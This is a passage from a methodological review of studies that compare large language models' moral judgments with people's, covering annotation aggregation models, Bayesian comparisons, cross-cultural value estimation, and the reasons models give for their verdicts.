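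To compare LLMs with people, they used the comments about everyday life, which had six annotators. They took out one annotator at a time, built the reference labels from the others, and scored both the excluded person and the LLMs against those labels. This is the fair kind of comparison that He and colleagues recommend for ratings. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of an annotator's flags that are right) and recall R (the share of the flagged texts in the reference that the annotator also flags):

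F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

GPT-4 scored 0.66 and people scored 0.59 in averages that gave more weight to annotators with more labels, compared with 0.60 and 0.57 in unweighted averages. GPT-4's lead was largest on care and sanctity, at 10 points each in the weighted averages. But when the comparison used the best human annotator for each foundation, people scored 0.71 and GPT-4 scored 0.69. People also scored slightly higher, at 0.84 to 0.81, on the simpler question of whether a comment had any moral content.

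Bulla and colleagues explain that an LLM can beat a single annotator because its labels resemble the average human judgment more closely than one person's do. This seems right, and it is more modest than the claim that the LLM understands morality better than people. The "majority" also needed only half of the remaining annotators to mark a foundation, so when two remained, one mark was enough.

Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, counted a comment as expressing a moral foundation if any one annotator flagged it, and kept comments on which annotators disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 69.5% of the Reddit comments that expressed sanctity and 31.6% of those that expressed care. They conclude that LLMs systematically underdetect moral content and recommend smaller models trained for the task, such as a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa.

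DeBERTa had an advantage, however, because it had trained on labels made by the any-flag rule, while the LLMs had to infer how inclusive to be. On Reddit, its F1 for care was 0.71 after training on other Reddit comments but 0.615 after training on tweets, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 0.613. The same change reduced its lead on sanctity from 0.11 to 0.06.

A different prompt also changed how often the LLMs flagged a concern. On tweets, it reduced the share of sanctity cases that Claude Sonnet 4 missed from 64.6% to 41.7%, but raised its false positives from 9.5% to 21.9%. Some of the misses therefore came from a high threshold for flagging a concern rather than an inability to detect it.

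An invented example shows how much the rule matters. Suppose 30% of texts are moral, and three people label each text. Each person catches half of the moral texts and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, independently of the others. An LLM labels every text correctly. Its apparent error rates would be:

| Reference label | Moral texts the LLM seems to miss | Other texts it seems to flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|
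| Any single flag | 42% | 7% |
| Majority of three | 12% | 18% |

A perfect annotator looks timid under one rule and overeager under the other, and neither rule reveals that it makes no mistakes.

### How the Dawid-Skene model weighs the labels

Both rules treat annotators as interchangeable, although one annotator may flag almost everything and another almost nothing. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a probabilistic model that accounts for such differences. According to *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), they wanted to combine doctors' diagnoses. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the move from majority voting to such models a milestone.

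The model assumes that every text has a true label that nobody observes. A share π of all texts is moral. Each annotator has two rates of their own: how often they flag texts that are moral and how often they flag texts that are not. Given the true label, the annotators' answers are independent. The probability that text i has true label k, given its annotations, is then

Pr(zᵢ = k) ∝ πₖ × Πⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

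Here zᵢ is the true label of text i, πₖ is the share of texts with label k, and θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator j gives the answer yᵢⱼ if the true label is k. Π means these probabilities are multiplied together. The result is a posterior probability, the probability of a hypothesis given the data and prior assumptions.

With the numbers from the invented example, suppose one of the three people flags a text and the other two don't.

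- If the text is moral, the probability of these answers is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. Multiplied by the 30% share of moral texts, this gives 0.0375.
- If it isn't moral, the probability is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081. Multiplied by 70%, this gives 0.0567.
- The posterior probability that the text is moral is 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.0567), or about 0.40.

| Flags out of three | Posterior probability of "moral" | Majority rule | Any-flag rule |
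|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 1 | 0.40 | no | yes |
| 2 | 0.86 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.98 | yes | yes |

The two rules give different labels only to texts with a single flag, which are the texts whose labels are least certain under the model. The probability that such a text is moral also depends on who flagged it. It rises from 0.40 to 0.77 if that person wrongly flags only 2% of non-moral texts, and falls to 0.18 if they wrongly flag 30%.

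Nobody knows the annotators' rates in advance. The usual method, described in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013), uses provisional rates to calculate the probability of each possible true label, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the rates. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much. An annotator who often agrees with other reliable annotators ends up with good estimated rates and more influence.

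Rates based on only a few labels can be badly wrong, a weakness that *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) calls overfitting. A Bayesian version reduces the problem by giving the rates a prior distribution, which describes what values are plausible before seeing the data. Skorski and Landowska use a prior with an expected annotator accuracy of 80%, but it has the weight of only two or three observations, so it hardly matters after a hundred labels. A prior that favors annotators being right more often than wrong also keeps the model from swapping the categories. Without it, a solution in which "moral" means "not moral" and every annotator is usually wrong would fit the data equally well.

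### LLMs as additional annotators

For *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska fitted this model to more than 250,000 human annotations of over 100,000 texts:

| Collection | Texts | Annotations | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 33,686 | 128,454 | 23 trained |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 61,226 | 6 trained |
| News excerpts | 54,867 | 73,001 | 654 crowd workers |

Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick labeled each text as true or false for each foundation. The researchers added one LLM at a time to the human annotators and used the statistical model to estimate the rates for the humans and the LLM together. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes an earlier version of this approach, in which a classifier is added to help score the human annotators. In this study, the researchers were interested in the score of the added LLM.

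On average, the LLMs missed 19.4% of the texts that expressed a moral foundation, while people missed 52.7%. The LLMs wrongly flagged 16.1% of the other texts, and people 10.1%. The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of moral texts caught and the share of other texts left unflagged. Across three LLMs, three collections and five foundations, 38 of the 45 rankings by this score placed the LLM at or above the 75th percentile of annotators.

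These results differ sharply from those in the same researchers' earlier paper. On the same Reddit comments, Claude Sonnet 4's miss rate for sanctity was 69.5% by the any-flag rule and 7.9% by the Dawid-Skene model. Its false-positive rate changed much less, from 6.4% to 9.5%. The prompts may have differed, but the change in reference labels probably explains most of the gap. Many comments with a single sanctity flag counted as misses under the any-flag rule, while the Dawid-Skene model could treat that flag as a mistake.

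Some results were weaker. When the question was whether a text expressed any of the five foundations, the LLMs' balanced accuracy was close to people's average or below it:

| Annotator | Tweets | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 62% |
| People, on average | 72% | 75% |

DeepSeek and Llama were at the 14th percentile on Reddit, which is last place in a group of six people and one LLM. False positives probably explain much of this, since they add up across foundations. If errors were independent, a comment that expressed no foundation would have a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged for at least one at Claude's false positive rates on Reddit, compared with 26% at people's average rates.

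The LLMs scored 85% to 95% on the same question for the news excerpts, but Skorski and Landowska call this category inherently unreliable in that collection. It records only positive labels, so an excerpt without moral content looks the same as one that nobody marked. They also tested GPT-5 mini, but only on the news excerpts, where it did well on care and fairness but was about average on authority, loyalty and sanctity, at the 45th to 49th percentile.

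### Do the LLMs outperform people?

Skorski and Landowska conclude that the LLMs "consistently outperform human annotators" and often find moral content that people miss. Their method improves on both simple rules, but it can't support a conclusion this strong.

This comparison scores the LLM against a truth estimated from the pooled labels, including the LLM's own, so the LLM's labels shift that truth toward its answers. Suppose an LLM catches 80% of moral texts and wrongly flags 16% of the rest, close to the averages above. If it joins the three people in the invented example and flags the text that only one of them flagged, the probability that the text is moral rises from 0.40 to 0.77. If it doesn't flag the text, the probability falls to 0.14.

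This circularity can do harm when the model's assumptions fail or texts have few labels. The news excerpts had an average of only 1.3 human annotations each, so an LLM that labels every excerpt supplies 43% of all labels. The LLM is also the only annotator that most of the crowd workers regularly overlap with. The LLMs consistently ranked high on this collection, which had the least human evidence to check them against.

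#### Errors that are not independent

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the central assumption that annotators' errors are independent given the true label. This is unlikely to hold for moral language. Some texts are sarcastic or depend on context that no annotator has, so annotators tend to make mistakes on the same texts. The basic Dawid-Skene model has no term for how difficult a text is. Trained annotators also learn the same guidelines and may therefore share blind spots.

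Shared errors make the annotation model too confident. In the invented example, two flags out of three give a probability of 0.86. If the second person had copied the first, the real evidence would be one flag out of two, and the probability would be 0.54. Shared errors can also raise or lower an LLM's score. If the LLM makes the same errors as people, both will look better than they are, but if it doesn't, its correct answers may count as mistakes. Newer models of annotation relax some of these assumptions. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* tests six models that differ in how they treat annotators' ability and the difficulty of items. Repeating the analysis with one of them would be a useful check.

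#### Misses or different standards

The statistical model also has to treat every disagreement as an annotator's error. But two annotators can disagree even when each applies their own standard perfectly. One may mark only the moral concerns that a text states openly, while the other also marks those it implies. If the inferred truth follows the more inclusive standard, the stricter annotator appears to miss half of the moral content.

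The paper's examples show how hard it can be to tell whether an annotator overlooked moral content or applied a different standard. In one, a Reddit user asks whether Emmanuel Macron should get rid of the Algerian dictator and adds that France did little to support the uprisings of 2010–2012. Claude marked care, fairness and authority, but no human annotator marked anything. Claude's reading is possible, but an annotator who treats this as a question about foreign policy hasn't clearly made a mistake.

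Another comment calls a therapist's behavior "immoral and extremely disrespectful". Claude marked all five foundations, and justified sanctity by saying that the comment treats confidentiality as sacred. The human labels include no foundation, even though the comment uses the word "immoral". The annotators may have chosen "thin morality", a separate label in the Reddit collection. Bulla and colleagues could not match this label to any of the five foundations, and *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* counted it as no foundation. If the annotators used it, they noticed the moral language but did not assign it to a foundation.

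An independent expert reviewed a selection of posts in which the LLMs had found much more moral content than people had, and sided with the LLMs in most cases. This is some evidence that people overlook moral content. But it is one person's opinion, and the selection included only one kind of disagreement, so it can't be used to estimate how often the LLMs overlook what people notice. A better check would mix both kinds of disagreement with ordinary cases and hide the source of each label. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* did part of this by having two members of its research team independently label 40 cases without seeing the LLMs' scores.

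#### Uncertain rankings and unequal costs

The rankings use only the most probable value of each error rate, although the paper presents its method as a way to capture uncertainty. A full Bayesian analysis would keep the whole range of plausible values. The average crowd worker labeled about 112 excerpts. If 15% of those expressed loyalty, the worker's miss rate for loyalty would depend on about 17 texts, and an estimate of 50% would have a standard error of 12 points, so many of the workers' ranks could change with slightly different data. The software can draw samples from the full posterior, which would show how often an LLM ranks in the top quarter.

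Balanced accuracy also gives the miss rate and the false positive rate equal weight, no matter how rare the concern is. At the average error rates above, LLMs make fewer total mistakes than people only when more than about 15% of texts express the concern. Sanctity is rarer than that on Reddit, where the error rates in the earlier paper imply that only about 10% of comments have even one sanctity flag. The averages also hide some large differences. Claude wrongly flagged care in 35.8% of the tweets that didn't express it, while people did so in 6.9%.

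The LLMs' low miss rate is valuable to researchers who want to find candidate texts and check them by hand, but their many false positives could distort estimates of how much public debate appeals to care.

### Treating strictness as a trait

Rasch models are another way to handle annotators with different standards. They come from educational testing, where some examiners grade more strictly than others. The models estimate how strict each rater is and adjust for it, rather than treating a strict rater's answers as errors.

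Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied a Rasch model to hate speech, a related but separate subject. Their data consist of 50,070 social media comments, which 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The model is

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that a rater chooses answer k (say, "strongly agree"), and pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next milder answer ("agree"). The odds of the harsher answer rise with the hatefulness of the comment (θ) and fall with the difficulty of the question (δ), the rater's threshold (α) and the extra step that answer k requires (τₖ). If one rater's threshold is one unit lower than another's, the first rater's odds of giving the harsher answer are about 2.7 times as high for any comment.

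Nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lower thresholds than the median person for labeling comments as hateful. Across 33 LLMs, more capable ones tended to have higher thresholds (r = 0.52). A scale built only from the LLMs' ratings put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But a comment had to be much more hateful for the LLMs than for people before they agreed that it was dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. A correlation between the two sets of scores would not have shown this difference.

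Researchers can also use the model to test whether a rater's threshold changes with the circumstances. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the less capable LLMs had significantly higher thresholds for calling something hateful. For one, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of a harsher answer fell by almost half. All nine LLMs also had lower thresholds for comments about Muslims than for comments in general.

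For moral judgments, a Rasch model could separate how harsh a rater is from how bad an act is, which an average rating can't do when different people rate different scenarios. But the model assumes that everyone's answers reflect the same underlying scale. If two groups rank the acts differently, as they may in different cultures, a single threshold for each rater can't capture the disagreement.

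### A Bayesian comparison of moral ratings

Researchers could also use Bayesian methods to compare LLMs' ratings of moral scenarios with people's. A hierarchical model would estimate a difference dᵢ for each scenario i, the LLM's rating minus the average that the whole human population would give. It would also assume that these differences are related:

dᵢ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

This means the differences follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation τ. The model estimates μ, τ and the individual differences together from the data.

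Each estimate then draws on the other scenarios, which statisticians call partial pooling. For given values of μ and τ, the estimate for a scenario is

wᵢ × (observed difference) + (1 − wᵢ) × μ, where wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + sᵢ²)

Here sᵢ is the standard error of the observed difference. Suppose an LLM rates an act 1.5 points lower than people do, while the average difference across scenarios is −0.4 and τ is 0.5. If only 10 people rated the act, with a standard deviation of 1.8, the weight wᵢ is 0.44 and the estimate is −0.88. With 200 raters, the weight is 0.94 and the estimate is −1.43. The estimate is closer to the average when fewer people rate the act. This adjustment is useful when a researcher selects the scenarios with the largest gaps, since some of those gaps will be large by chance.

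A bell curve with one average for all the differences does not suit an LLM that exaggerates, because pooling the differences toward an average near zero would hide the pattern. A better model would let the expected difference depend on the human rating, for example as μ + βhᵢ, where hᵢ is the average human rating and a positive β means that the LLM exaggerates. It could also include a term for each rater's general harshness and one for each wording of the prompt.

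#### The probability that a difference is negligible

The posterior distribution shows how probable each possible difference is. Researchers can choose a margin in advance, such as a quarter of a point in either direction, and calculate the probability that the difference lies inside it. Bayesian statisticians call this margin the region of practical equivalence.

In the earlier equivalence-test example, an LLM with an average difference of 0.05 points passed when the standard error was 0.10 and failed when it was 0.30. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior probabilities that the difference is negligible are 98% and 59%, respectively. The 59% is more informative than "failed" because it shows that the difference is still somewhat more likely to be negligible than not. In an ordinary significance test, the difference would not be significant in either case, and a correlation would not measure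 it at all.

The margin can also apply to single scenarios. If the average difference μ is almost certainly close to zero but τ is 1, only about 20% of scenarios have a difference of less than a quarter of a point. Reporting both figures would help readers avoid mistaking errors that cancel out for agreement.

Some of this can be done without Bayesian statistics. Conventional mixed models also use partial pooling, and equivalence tests also use a margin. The Bayesian version combines partial pooling and a margin in one analysis and gives a direct probability for the hypothesis of interest, but that probability depends partly on the prior.

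The prior has the most influence when the data are weak. Suppose a researcher believes beforehand that the average difference is probably small, and represents this belief with a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. This prior raises the probability of a negligible difference from 59% to 87% with the larger standard error, but only from 98% to 99% with the smaller one. The prior for τ also matters, especially with few scenarios, because it affects how strongly the estimates move toward the average. Researchers should therefore report the result under several reasonable priors.

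#### Related uses outside moral psychology

No published study of moral judgment appears to have used a difference for each scenario, partial pooling and a margin chosen in advance to compare LLMs with people. The closest examples come from research on language and strategic games.

*Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) tested LLMs on a communication game. In one part, 302 people chose a word to help someone else pick out an object, such as "circle" for the only circle in a group. The game had 100 versions with the same structure but different shapes, colors and textures. GPT-3.5's predictions could fit people's choices across all the versions combined, but only with some ways of combining them. Its predictions for individual versions did not match the variation in people's choices. Similarly, an LLM could reproduce the average effect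 of personal force on moral judgments but be wrong about which stories show it most.

In one of the games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The researchers fitted several explanations of how players anticipate each other to the choices of 67 people and seven groups of LLM players. They used partial pooling, in which each player's parameters are drawn from a distribution for that player's group. The best explanation for people's choices was that players consider how their own choices will influence the opponent. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in this game, but similar earnings alone would not show that it reasoned in the same way.

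Some existing moral data, such as the ratings that Schröder and colleagues collected for their original and reworded scenarios, could already support a hierarchical comparison. With only 30 pairs, the estimate of τ would be uncertain, but the analysis could show which of the LLMs' errors on the reworded items are large enough to matter and which may be due to confused or divided raters.

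## Differences between cultures and disagreement within them

How closely a model matches the average human judgment depends on whose judgments are averaged. In the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, Chinese participants rate homosexuality as less justifiable than Americans do, so no single answer can match both averages. An average also hides how much people disagree, as with the ratings for executing surrendering troops.

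### Estimating moral values in 48 countries

Researchers can ask a model for its own moral judgments and see which population's judgments they most resemble, or ask it to predict how a named population would answer. The model's own answers might resemble those of Americans even if it accurately predicts how Indonesians would answer, just as a well-informed American could describe Indonesian opinion without sharing it.

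*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested how well language models predict the moral views of people in different countries. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. In the study, 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. The questionnaire covers six concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewards that match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's age and sex makeup. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would respond, and repeated each question ten times.

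They measured the error for a country as the Euclidean distance between the model's estimates and the human averages across the six concerns, the same kind of distance Takemoto used for driverless cars. If every estimate is off by half a point, the distance is √(6 × 0.5²), or about 1.2.

The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries. The distance from human scores was largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. Dolan ranks the regions but doesn't give the distances, so the typical error there could have been a tenth of a point or a whole point.

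The team also surveyed 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. A second questionnaire, based on a theory that treats morality as a set of ways to cooperate, showed the same pattern in 63 countries. These checks make it unlikely that English prompts or the choice of questionnaire caused the result.

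Differences in how people use rating scales could explain part of these errors. Agreeing that children should learn loyalty to their country counts as moral concern, so a population that readily agrees with questionnaire statements will look more morally concerned than one that doesn't. A model that doesn't account for this habit still predicts the survey badly. But the habit would weaken Zewail's stronger claim, in the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, that models portray non-Western nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are". Rating habits can't explain all the errors, because the errors differed between moral concerns.

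The participants also answered online, so they may be more educated and connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If that makes their views more Western, the models' errors for the whole population could be larger than the study found.

### Asking in a population's own language

One possible remedy is to write the prompt in the language of the people concerned, since text in that language might carry their values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* by asking ten Chinese and ten American models for their own judgments. Each model answered in English and in Chinese, with an instruction saying it was American, one saying it was Chinese, or no such instruction. The team averaged 20 runs per condition.

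They used the same six-concern questionnaire, answered by 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. They also used 19 World Values Survey questions on whether acts such as divorce are justifiable, answered by 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American participants. They standardized each set of ratings to an average of zero and measured its cosine similarity to each person's ratings. Cosine similarity then equals Pearson's r, so it doesn't measure the errors in overall level that Zewail's team found.

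All 20 models responded more like Americans. Without any assigned nationality, and with models and people answering in the same language, the average similarity was about 0.30 higher for Americans on the World Values Survey questions and 0.18 higher on the moral questionnaire. (Five models refused to answer some of the survey questions, so the first figure comes from the other 15.) Combining these figures with the estimated effects of language and assigned nationality gives roughly the following American leads:

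| Prompt | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| English, "American" | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| English | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Chinese | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Chinese, "Chinese" | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Switching from English to Chinese cuts the lead by about a quarter on the survey questions and by less than a fifth on the questionnaire. Haslett and colleagues call the improvement slight, which seems fair for language alone. Combining the switch to Chinese with an assigned nationality cuts the survey lead by about two fifths, but the models remain closer to Americans in every row.

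Disagreement among the Chinese participants complicates the questionnaire result. When people in a country differ a lot, no single set of ratings matches them well. Even the average of the Chinese participants' own ratings was slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese participants, so a model that matched that average exactly would also appear slightly closer to Americans. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that the difference in similarity was substantially larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average. Much of the models' greater similarity to Americans came from care, which the models and Americans rated far higher than Chinese participants did.

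Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, covered many more countries with one model, GPT-4o-mini. They asked the model 13 questions that the World Values Survey shares with its European counterpart, ten times each in the languages of each country's survey. Where a country's survey used several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the share of questionnaires in each. The model's answers varied with the language, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

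The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging almost everywhere, more harshly than people did in most countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers stayed close to the range found in Western countries, whatever the language. Cultures differ a great deal on these topics. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) explains that people in Western, rich and democratic societies commonly regard sexual behavior as a matter of personal freedom, while more community-oriented cultures may treat it as a collective moral issue. People in nearly every country rejected political violence, but the model's answers on it varied widely between languages.

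Representing each country by its survey languages removes some of the differences between countries. Spanish was the only survey language in Argentina, Mexico, Peru and nine other places, so all of them get the same model answers. In Kenya, 86% of the questionnaires were in English, so the model's score for Kenya is based mostly on the same answers that represent Britain. Language is a poor label for culture when several cultures share it, and naming the country in the prompt would be a fairer test of what the model can do.

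*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) compared 19 models' answers to moral dilemmas in more than 100 languages with 40 million human responses from over 200 countries. Most models did not match human preferences closely, but they did about as well in languages with little available text as in major ones. A shortage of text in a language may therefore not be the main obstacle, at least for choices about whom to save. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' judgments changed with the language but had only sparse and inconsistent links to the values of its native speakers. Showing that a model fits a culture therefore requires comparing its answers with those of people from that culture, not just showing that its answers change with the language.

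### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Disagreement within a single population calls for a comparison of whole distributions. Suppose 60% of people find an act acceptable and a model gives the same verdict every time:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% |
| Model | 100% | 0% |

Suppose 60% of people judge an action "acceptable" and a model always gives that answer. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½(0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4. With only two possible verdicts, this equals the difference between the two "acceptable" shares. The model would get a perfect score if compared with the majority label. If it always answered "unacceptable" instead, the distance would be 0.6.

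The distance between a model's judgments and people's has to be calculated for each dilemma and then averaged. Otherwise, a model that finds every act acceptable in 60% of the dilemmas and unacceptable in the rest would appear to match people who split 60 to 40 in favor on every dilemma, because the overall share of "acceptable" judgments is 60% for both.

When answers are ratings on a scale, total variation distance ignores how far apart they are. If everyone rates an act −3, a model that always says −2 and a model that always says +4 both get the maximum distance of 1. The earth mover's distance is the average number of scale points the answers would have to move to match, which is 1 for the first model and 7 for the second, so it is the better choice when small errors do little harm.

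### Models' verdicts on dilemmas that divide people

Russo and colleagues compared models with Reddit users by the difference in their shares of "acceptable" judgments. They first had GPT-4o-mini retell each post without the forum's typical language, because Reddit posts are common in training data and models tend to side with the narrator. They then kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the model never recognized as coming from the forum. To check the retellings, they had one group of people read the originals and another read the retellings. The two groups gave the same answers about the main facts 86% to 92% of the time.

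The dilemmas fall into five groups of nearly equal size, from those on which 50% to 60% of people agreed to those on which at least 90% did. The GPT models' errors grew as agreement fell, but some of this growth is plain arithmetic, since a model that always gives the majority verdict misses by 5 points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. Two simple rules therefore help to interpret the results (their scores assume that dilemmas are spread evenly within each group):

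| Rule or method | Average error, most divided dilemmas | Average error, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict every time | 45 points | 25 points |
| Coin toss | 5 points | 25 points |
| GPT models | 34 points | 25 points |
| Ten models answering in turn | 31 points | 22 points |
| Russo and colleagues' remedy | 5 points | 8 points |

On average, the GPT models did no better than either rule. They beat the majority rule on the dilemmas that divided people most, so they must have done worse than it on some of the clearer ones, where they sometimes disagreed with most people.

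Giving the models an age and gender drawn from the forum's users didn't help. Temperature, a setting that only changes how random the answers are, mattered more. In the preprint, Russo and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini's average error was 34 points at a temperature of zero and 25 at a temperature of one. That nine-point difference is larger than most of the differences between the models.

#### Which values the models mention

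Each person and each model also gave a reason for the verdict. Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values in these reasons, then grouped them into 60 kinds with the help of five human reviewers. Nine of the ten most frequent values were the same for models and people, but the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

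Some of this gap is expected, because a large group of people will mention more values than a few models asked repeatedly. The gap still matters for a user who asks a question several times to hear different considerations, because the answers are likely to keep returning to autonomy, care and well-being.

#### The remedy

Russo and colleagues' remedy, called Dynamic Moral Profiling, changes the values in the prompt from one answer to the next. It works as follows:

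1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values overall.
2. Estimate the shares for each topic, such as family or work, allowing them to depart moderately from the overall shares.
3. For each answer, draw a small set of values at random from the topic's shares and weight them by importance.
4. Ask the model to judge the dilemma in light of those values.

One example is a parent who can afford to pay for a brother's graduate school but declines. A prompt that stresses duties to one's children may produce the verdict "acceptable", while one that stresses family solidarity may produce "unacceptable". The prompts never include the human verdicts.

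The average error fell from 22 points to 8, and the top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. When the team drew from the six broad concerns of moral foundations theory instead of the 60 values, the error was no lower than with the earlier methods, so added variety alone does not explain the gain. Random verdicts could not explain it either, since a coin toss would miss by 25 points overall.

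The 8-point error may be somewhat too low, because the value shares came from people's reasons about the same dilemmas. On 300 new dilemmas from the same forum, the error fell from 24 points to 11, and the 11-point error is the better guide to future use. The 5-point error on the most divided dilemmas also needs replication, because a model that answered 32 times, each time with exactly the right probability, would still miss by about 7 points on average through chance.

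Russo and colleagues point out that all the verdicts came from an English-speaking forum, whose norms are probably Anglo-American. Applying the method to Morocco or Indonesia would first require new data on people's reasons.

### Whether an adviser should reproduce disagreement

One could reply that none of this matters for advice. A parent who asks about the brother's tuition wants a considered answer. A model that reproduced a 60/40 split would in effect choose its answer at random, so two parents with the same problem would often get opposite advice.

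A model that matches the spread of human judgments can agree with individual people less often than one that always gives the majority verdict. In the 60/40 example, a model that always says "acceptable" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while one that says "acceptable" 60% of the time agrees in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). If the minority is mistaken, reproducing its verdict in 40% of conversations has no obvious benefit.

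The reply is right about verdicts, but an adviser can give the same verdict every time and still tell the parent that people are divided and what each side finds important. Russo and colleagues tried this by combining several value profiles into a single answer. A hundred people compared these combined answers with ordinary ones and found the combined answers clearly more pluralistic and about as clear and useful. Overall, they preferred the combined answers only slightly, by 51.6% to 48.4%. People may value hearing several views less than researchers expect, or the ordinary answers may already have been balanced enough for them.

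Human advisers disagree, so people who consult them hear a range of opinions. If everyone instead consults one model that always gives the majority verdict, a view held by 40% of people gradually disappears from the advice people receive. This is a reason for the model to mention the minority view in contested cases, though not to give it at random as the verdict.

Researchers most need to know how much people's moral judgments vary when they use a model in place of a population. To simulate a survey, predict how many people will object to a policy, or find a scenario that splits opinion, they need to know what share of people hold each view. Asking the model to estimate those shares or the standard deviation of people's ratings, as in the study by Dillion, Liu and colleagues, will probably work better than collecting the model's own verdicts. Disagreement between annotators also matters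 when a project's labels are supposed to reflect more than one standard. Variation matters much less to a psychologist who only wants to rank acts by their average rating.

Models that give advice across cultures also need to distinguish predicting opinion from adopting it. Chinese participants in the World Values Survey find corporal punishment more justifiable than Americans do. A model advising a parent in Beijing needs to predict what the parent's relatives would think, but it doesn't have to recommend corporal punishment. Dolan gives the example of a mental health chatbot that puts individual boundaries ahead of family loyalty for an East Asian user. Such advice might be defensible, but a chatbot that underestimates how much loyalty matters to the family will also misjudge what the user would lose by following the advice.

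## Studies of the reasons and advice that models give

Two people may both condemn closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbor, one because it is rude and the other because the neighbor needs help. If the person outside is instead a healthy teenager, the first will still object, but the second may not. A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons, so some researchers ask models for their reasons too.

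However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. An explanation written after a verdict can't have caused it. One written before the verdict can influence it, but the model might have given the same verdict without explaining first.

Whether a model gives its reasons before or after deciding also affects which reasons it gives. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Another model sorted the reasons into eight consequentialist kinds (about outcomes, such as saving more lives) and eight deontological kinds (about rules and duties, such as treating everyone equally). Models more often gave deontological reasons when they wrote them before deciding, and consequentialist reasons when they wrote them afterward.

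The models may decide differently under the two orders, so this result doesn't prove that either set of reasons is false. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, reversing the order changed more than a fifth of the verdicts. The sorting is also debatable, because it counts "save the vulnerable" as deontological and "save the strong" as consequentialist, though a person could favor either for its outcome. But the result shows that researchers can't treat a single explanation as a model's standing moral view.

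Kasat, Singh and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, raise the related possibility that post-training teaches models to write text that resembles mature moral judgment without the reasoning behind it. Researchers can check a stated reason by removing the fact it cites from the scenario. If a model says it saved a pedestrian because she was a doctor, it should become less likely to save her when the scenario no longer mentions her job.

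### Same verdict, different principles

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models choose from the same list. The study used 500 items from ETHICS, a widely used collection of moral test questions, taking 100 from each of its five parts. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of items, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.85.

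Anyone who judged an everyday act wrong also chose one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, helping others and respect. To compare two sets of choices, A and B, Machidon and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

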